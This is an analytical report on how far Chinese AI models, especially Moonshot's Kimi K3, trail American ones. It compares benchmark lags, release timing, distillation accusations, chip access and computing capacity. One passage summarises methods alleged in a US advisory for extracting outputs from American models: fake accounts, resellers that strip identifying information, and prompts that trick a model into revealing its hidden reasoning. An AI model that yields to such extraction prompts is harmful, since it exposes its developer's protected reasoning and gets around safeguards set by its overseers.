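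The scale is arbitrary, like Arena's, so a percentage gap would be meaningless here too. Epoch AI apparently set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, since those scores have no margin of error. Converting the gap to months avoids the problem because the gap and the pace of progress are both measured in points, which cancel out when one is divided by the other.

The gap also varies by task, which a single number doesn't show. scaling01 found that K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, even though K3 is well ahead of that model on the index. A company choosing a model for mathematics would therefore see a longer lag than the index implies, while a company that builds websites might see no lag at all.

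### From 5 points to 4.4 months

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points per year between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 2026. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of the 13 models that set a new record in that period, all of them American. At that pace, the 5.15-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 equals 4.4 months (5.15 / 14 × 12).

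K3's 90% range is 154.74 to 159.70, which puts the gap between 2.4 and 6.6 months if Fable 5's score is exactly right. But Fable 5's own range, 159.33 to 165.76, slightly overlaps K3's. The two models were scored on many of the same tests, so their scores probably share some of the error, and shared error doesn't affect the gap.

Comparing release dates gives a similar estimate without assuming a pace of progress. The first US model to score higher than K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, 4.4 months before K3. The last record-holder that K3 beat was GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, 5.3 months before K3. US models therefore passed K3's level between those dates, which puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 calculated the same range in July from a preliminary K3 score of 155.53, so the later correction to the score did not change the lag.

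This table applies the same calculation to earlier Chinese models, each of which had the highest score of any Chinese model when it came out. One lag runs from the release of the first US model that scored higher, and the other from the release of the last US record-holder that the Chinese model beat.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Since a US model scored higher | Since the US record it beat |
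|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 months | 7.6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 months | 6.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months |

K3 is closer to the leading US models than the three models before it, but only a few weeks closer than GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max. On this index, Chinese models had been about five months behind since April, and K3 continued the trend. DeepSeek-R1's two figures are far apart because OpenAI's o1 had made a large jump a month earlier, and R1 scored between o1 and the models that preceded o1.

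In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The four-month minimum fits R1's lag if it is measured as 4.3 months but not as 1.1, so Epoch AI probably counts from the date of the record that a Chinese model beat. Counted that way, K3's lag is 5.3 months, which is below the average but above the minimum.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in capability. Before September 2024, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate K3's distance from Fable 5 would have taken more than ten months to cover. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that the lag has fallen but "the months are denser now". The lag in months matters to a defender who needs time to prepare for new hacking tools, but the difference in points matters more to someone who wants the best answer today.

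### How release dates move the gap

Companies release models at intervals, so the gap between the best US and Chinese models changes suddenly, narrowing when a Chinese model launches and widening when an American one does. Between launches, the backward lag of the best Chinese model grows by one day each day.

Reports from the day of a Chinese launch show the lag at its lowest, as the Artificial Analysis index illustrates in the weeks around K3's launch. On 15 July the best Chinese model was GLM-5.2, which yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts level with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had come out on 5 March, so China was 4.3 months behind. K3 cut the lag to 1.2 months the next day. By 24 August, when Sing Tao Daily printed its headline, 76 days had passed since Fable 5's release, so the lag was back up to 2.5 months unless another Chinese model had overtaken K3.

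The lag also depends on which launch date is used. A study of open-weight models might use 27 July, when Moonshot published K3's weights, which would lengthen the lag behind Fable 5 from 37 days to 48. Fable 5's date is complicated too, because Artificial Analysis (2026) described the model as unavailable on 16 June, a week after its launch.

Eight days after K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 61, so K3's gap to the best US model grew from 3 points to 4. K3's backward lag didn't change, because Fable 5 was still the first US model to have passed 57. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5, so the top US score there stayed the same.

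The August update to the Artificial Analysis index raised Opus 5's score to 63 and K3's to 60. Sing Tao compared K3 with Fable 5, which scored 62, and so left out the top model, Opus 5. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 66. This put K3 6 points behind the best US model, up from 3 the week before, although neither K3 nor the test had changed.

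DeepSeek-R1 followed a similar pattern in early 2025. It briefly matched the best American model that February in Stanford's Arena figures, but on Epoch AI's index it was about 3 points below o1. That gap grew to more than 7 points by 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, because DeepSeek didn't release a better model until late May.

A Chinese model's tie with the American leader seldom lasts, because the leader changes often. The 13 record-setting models on Epoch AI's index came out 53 days apart on average. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has held it for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese laboratory that takes two months to test and release a model that matches today's leader will often release it after a new leader has appeared.

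Release dates also don't show when a company finished a model, and American labs may hold theirs back longer than Chinese labs do.

### "Weeks" against the measurements

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a "couple of weeks" in its headline. The article cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. His evidence included K3's place on the Artificial Analysis index.

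On that index, the gap of 37 days, a little over five weeks, can defensibly be called "weeks" but not "a couple of weeks". Sol's release only seven days before K3 may have suggested the shorter gap, but K3 scored 2 points below Sol, so the time between the two launches doesn't measure the lag.

Earlier Chinese models also had short lags on the Artificial Analysis index. The table compares each model's backward lag at release. The Artificial Analysis figures for the first two models come from yaroslavvb. The Epoch AI figures count from the first US model that scored higher.

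| Model | Artificial Analysis | AISI's short cyber tasks | Epoch AI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | 8.5 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4.3 months | 6.9 months | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 months | – | 4.4 months | – |

V4-Pro is the most instructive case because all four testers measured it. The Decoder suspected CAISI, a US government agency, of a political agenda, and contrasted its result with the steadier gap on the Artificial Analysis index. But CAISI's finding of an eight-month gap is hard to dismiss as politics, because Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, also finds that GPT-5 was the first American model to rank above V4-Pro.

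The difference more likely comes from the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, which Chinese laboratories have concentrated on. Epoch AI's index gives more room to mathematics and puzzles, where K3 is weaker. The two indexes' lags differ by more than three months for every model in the table, so comparing K3's 1.2 months with CAISI's eight months for V4-Pro would greatly exaggerate the change since the spring. Axios came close to doing this when it cited the eight-month figure and suggested that the "cushion may have collapsed".

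Both indexes show K3 closer to the frontier than V4-Pro was. On Epoch AI's index, the lag roughly halved, from 8.5 months to 4.4. But Moonshot's own K2.6, released four days before V4-Pro in April, was the best Chinese model that month and was five months behind by the same measure. K3's lag is less than three weeks shorter than that.

A small gap in Arena points can be a long gap in months. In the text ranking, K3 was 23 points behind Fable 5 in late July, but it was also below Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. Its backward lag in that ranking was therefore at least 5.3 months at launch. It had no lag in front-end coding, where it ranked first.

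Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. His estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it draws on users' experiences, which the indexes leave out, as well as benchmarks. He thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and Moonshot's published scores come from the model's highest effort setting. If he is right, even Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4 months is somewhat too short for people who use K3 in their daily work.

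## From one model's score to a country's lead

K3's scores and lags describe one company's product. The August claim was about two countries, and getting from K3 to China takes an argument:

1. K3 scores close to the best American models.
2. Those models represent what American laboratories can do.
3. K3 represents what Chinese laboratories can do by their own means.
4. Therefore the American lead in AI is small.

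The scores support the opening premise on some tests, though less well on harder ones. Even someone who fully accepts the premise can reject the conclusion. American laboratories may have better models than the ones they sell, Moonshot may have depended on American models and chips, and a lead in AI may involve more than test scores.

### Models missing from the rankings

The July and August rankings left out Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, which Fortune (2026) described as reportedly the most capable model for cybersecurity. Because Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, the two probably perform alike on requests that Fable's safeguards allow. The omission therefore matters a lot for hacking but probably little for web design.

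Models that were still in development are harder to judge. Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after K3, so Anthropic must have nearly finished it by K3's launch. Counting it then would have put K3 four points behind on the Artificial Analysis index instead of three. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had larger leads over K3 by September, but it isn't clear how far along either was in July.

The US government also affected which models the public could use. Besides delaying GPT-5.6, it abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos in June over security concerns, as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard, reports. If Moonshot had launched K3 in the last week of June, its 57 points would have beaten the best American model on general sale, Claude Opus 4.8, which had 56. Newspapers could then have announced a Chinese lead even though no American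 laboratory had become less capable.

Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but the evidence is thin. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator, ChrisGPT, who wrote that Moonshot was evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If that is right, Moonshot had a version of K3 two or three months before its release, though that version may have been much weaker than the one it launched.

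Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish quickly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Scientific American, argues that releasing a model's weights lets a company gain influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Some American analysts expected Beijing to give up open weights once Chinese models became strategically important, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, but Moonshot published K3's weights. The release doesn't rule out a better unreleased model, though training one would take chips that Chinese laboratories are short of.

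The public rankings therefore probably understate the American lead, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. They could become more misleading if American companies test their models for longer before release. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in September. The public lag is six months, but the true lag is eight. If the American company waits until June to release its model, the public lag drops to three months while the true lag stays at eight.

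ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese companies would also lose time, because they learn from American models after release. If the wait pushed the Chinese model back to December, the public lag would return to six months and the true lag would grow to 11. The main dispute about K3 is also over how much Chinese companies learn this way.

### The accusation against Moonshot

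On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of having "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some of its skill without repeating all the trial and error, which can save a lot of work. American laboratories now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In an example from the same article, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

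Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which could switch between access methods to avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such a watermark would be a recognizable trace of one model in another's answers, and would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. But *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

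The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation. At the end of July, Beijing in turn accused American companies of copying Chinese models.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. This is an objection to the word "theft" and doesn't tell us whether Moonshot used Fable's answers or how much they helped. Kratsios himself defended what he called legitimate distillation, which companies use to make smaller and more efficient models, according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios,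 2026).

### Was there enough time to copy Fable?

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the charge with a joke. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

His timeline leaves out Fable's first release, when the public could use the model for up to a week after 9 June. Including that period, Fable was available for about three weeks before K3's launch. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but distillation doesn't require doing so. Developers first give a model its basic abilities in a long and expensive stage called pretraining, then refine it in post-training. Chan told Lin that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 in the spring and then used Fable's answers in post-training.

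It could also have collected a useful amount of data in that time. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, an average of about 7 million per company per month. At that rate, one company could collect about 5 million in three weeks, six times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small model. K3 is far larger, so the same data might have helped it less. The calculation shows only that Xian's argument is inconclusive. If ChrisGPT is right about the spring evaluation, Fable could have contributed to the final version but not the early one.

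Moonshot could also have learned from older models. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025 to improve Kimi, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If the allegation is true, it matters much less whether Moonshot had enough time with Fable.

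The agencies also detailed the methods, including fake accounts, resellers that strip identifying information from requests, and prompts that trick a model into revealing its reasoning. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

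### What the evidence supports

There is a fairly strong case that Moonshot collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and the agencies may have relied partly on their data, so the accusations aren't fully independent.

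Anthropic says its new defenses have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and that they may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. It would have little reason to accept that loss if it had invented the problem.

Much less public evidence supports the charge that Moonshot used Fable in particular to build K3. The Hindustan Times article mentions that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to identify itself that way from the many AI-written pages on the internet.

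The evidence also does not show how many points distillation added to K3's scores. The best way to find out would be to train a second K3 without the American outputs, which only Moonshot could do. The agencies' claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models therefore goes beyond what is publicly known about K3. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) quotes Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, who attributes much of K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

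Proof of distillation wouldn't make K3's scores false, because a model that learned to repair programs from Claude's repairs can still repair them. But a distilled model may do worse on tasks unlike those it copied. In a diplomatic cable in April, the US State Department warned that such models can look comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the original's full performance. K3.1 Pro's uneven results on newer tests are consistent with that warning, although Moonshot's focus on particular kinds of task would also explain them.

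### Where the chips came from

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American rules keep from Chinese companies.

This accusation has better support from outside the government. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips. Their account covers the type of chip but not the Thai servers. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was also formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Two days after the launch, O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan* that Moonshot hadn't said what hardware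 it used.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still legally rent time on them through foreign cloud services, so Moonshot's use of servers in Thailand may have been legal in July. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November now covers some of these overseas data centers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

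The chips' American origin matters more to the argument about China's position than whether Moonshot broke a rule. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* presented K3 as an apparent triumph despite export controls. If Moonshot used Blackwell chips, K3 shows that a Chinese company got around the controls, but not that it could do without American hardware.

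Moonshot's plans suggest that it can't yet do so easily. The Information reported that the company was seeking more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, which it wants to make significantly larger than K3. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year.

### Could China lead without American models to follow?

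ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work closely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the Hindustan Times article, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Nobody can check these estimates directly, but if either is right, K3's distance from Fable 5 understates how far behind China would be on its own.

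The two estimates measure slightly different kinds of help. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training tasks for less, and read what American researchers publish, so blocking distillation would remove only part of the help.

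Arguably, a country also doesn't have to build everything itself for its products to count as its own. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged basing a leading product on Moonshot's K2.5, and people still treat that product as evidence about American software. K3 counts in full towards what Chinese companies could offer their customers in August 2026, however Moonshot made it. Its origins matter for predicting whether China could move ahead of the United States, or keep up if American companies closed off access.

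Some leading figures in Chinese AI have doubts about that. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make Claude hard to surpass. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower".

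K3's best results count against the strongest version of this view. At launch, K3 was 48 points ahead of Fable 5 in Arena's front-end ranking. A model that had only imitated Fable would be unlikely to do that. Later, K3.1 Pro tied for first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A laboratory can start from copied answers and improve on them with its own reinforcement learning, and Chinese companies have made important discoveries, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while running. These companies can clearly lead on some tasks, but K3 didn't come close to leading across most tasks on the broader indexes.

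In April, Kratsios predicted that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The autumn was an early test of that prediction. By late November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in a month.

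The gap grew only because Anthropic's new release raised the best American score by 7 points, so it is weaker support for Kratsios than it seems. K3.1 Pro's score had risen by a point, and Moonshot had launched the model in October, so the new defenses may have had little time to affect it. The next generation of Chinese models will be a better test, though the new limits on overseas computing will make it hard to tell which restriction caused any delay.

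### A small gap in scores and a large gap in computing power

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Our latest work*).

Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the site. It estimated the site's electrical power from how much heat the equipment could remove, and then estimated the number of chips from the power, as described in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. It also checked the power estimate against the substation and the backup generators.

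The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The table's estimates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

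Colossus 2 has nearly 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger but uses only 5.6 times as much power, because its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power. They also cost less for the same amount of computing, with Horinger costing about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $32,000. China's abundant electricity therefore doesn't make up for its shortage of good chips.

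Horinger was even smaller when K3 came out. It had about 41,000 H100-equivalents in July and roughly doubled in mid-August, when a new building began operating. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028 and Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million a year earlier.

Comparing two sites gives only a rough comparison of two countries. There is no sign that Moonshot trained K3 at Horinger, and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share Colossus 2. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a broader estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on chips: the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, even though Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind.

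The institute estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including chips its companies rent abroad. Horinger would be less than 2% of that. The total should reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the capacity.

So a 16-fold difference in computing power corresponded to a difference of only about half a year in results. This is partly because each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each new level of ability took ten times as much, for example, a laboratory with 16 times the computing power would be only 1.2 levels ahead. The factor of ten is invented, but any multiplicative rule turns a large advantage in chips into a much smaller one in scores.

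Efficiency also made up some of the difference. Chinese companies have worked hard to get more out of each chip. K3, for example, uses under 4% of its parameters for each token. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed by DW, argues that American export controls forced them to be "more creative and efficient". But American laboratories can adopt the same methods, particularly when Chinese companies publish them, and then apply them to many more chips. Companies can also get by with less computing power by copying other laboratories' innovations and training on their models' outputs, according to Epoch AI, but both methods require another laboratory to develop something first.

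A computing advantage can also matter in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. Companies need chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train their best model. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was behind schedule, and one of the sources for that report said the new restrictions on overseas computing could delay it until 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America's chips will decide the competition if AI progress speeds up dramatically in the next few years. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if that happened only in the 2030s, when it might have enough chips of its own as well as more energy. Huawei has a long way to go. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.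 (AI chips need this memory to keep them supplied with data.)

K3's closeness to Fable 5 therefore doesn't show that China has nearly matched the resources American companies are using to build Fable's successors, although none of this makes K3 a worse model.

### Who argues for a small or a large gap

Axios, which had announced that China had "erased" America's lead, argued partly that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American laboratories moved ahead again. This argument is more defensible than the headline, since DeepSeek had also come close to the frontier in early 2025 and other Chinese companies did so again. But a good follower would also catch up quickly, so speed is little evidence of who would lead.

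David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, called K3 "concerning" and blamed opposition to data centers and proposals for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

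K3 is weak evidence that regulation was to blame. Anthropic's proposal was not in force, and it was only five weeks old, so it can't explain a model that took months to build. The government's delay of GPT-5.6 and withdrawal of Fable are better examples for Sacks, but those decisions limited access to finished models. His warning about the future is more reasonable, because a long pause in American development could end the US lead if Chinese companies really are only months behind.

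80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* starts from almost the same lag but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that China keeps up only with American help, so the United States could slow down without simply handing over the lead. Sacks and 80,000 Hours disagree more about what Chinese companies would do if American progress slowed than about today's gap.

Technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek's release in 2025. The comparison has held up fairly well, since American models pulled further ahead after both releases. Moorhead did expect K3 to hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, which a cheaper model can do without being the best. Graylin's claim that 98% of customers wouldn't pay much more for a slightly better model is also about what people will buy, not which country has the more capable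 AI.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, was more impressed. He said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year" and marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. The main evidence for that was Arena's ranking, and both Arena and Moonshot benefited from the attention.

Many people on Chinese social media greeted K3 with pride. One blogger called it a "source of our glory" and wrote that distillation couldn't produce a model of such quality. Zhang and Liang, who run companies that have to build the next models, have worried more about imitation.

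Many people who describe the gap have something to gain from its size. Moonshot, which was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong, is more attractive to investors if the gap is small. A small gap also helps American companies that oppose regulation, and Semafor cited a Bloomberg columnist who called China's progress a potential "gift" to them for that reason. A large gap helps to justify the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were reportedly preparing to sell shares too.

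Anthropic benefits from a more specific account: China is close enough to be a threat, but stays close only by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. This account supports stricter controls on chips and distillation, which would also protect Anthropic from a cheaper competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company wants to sell more chips in China, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check which models and which kind of gap each speaker means.

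Better measurements might not end the argument either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, writes that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. She thinks fear of losing to China leads people to overreact to selected evidence, even when tests keep showing that Chinese models are months behind.
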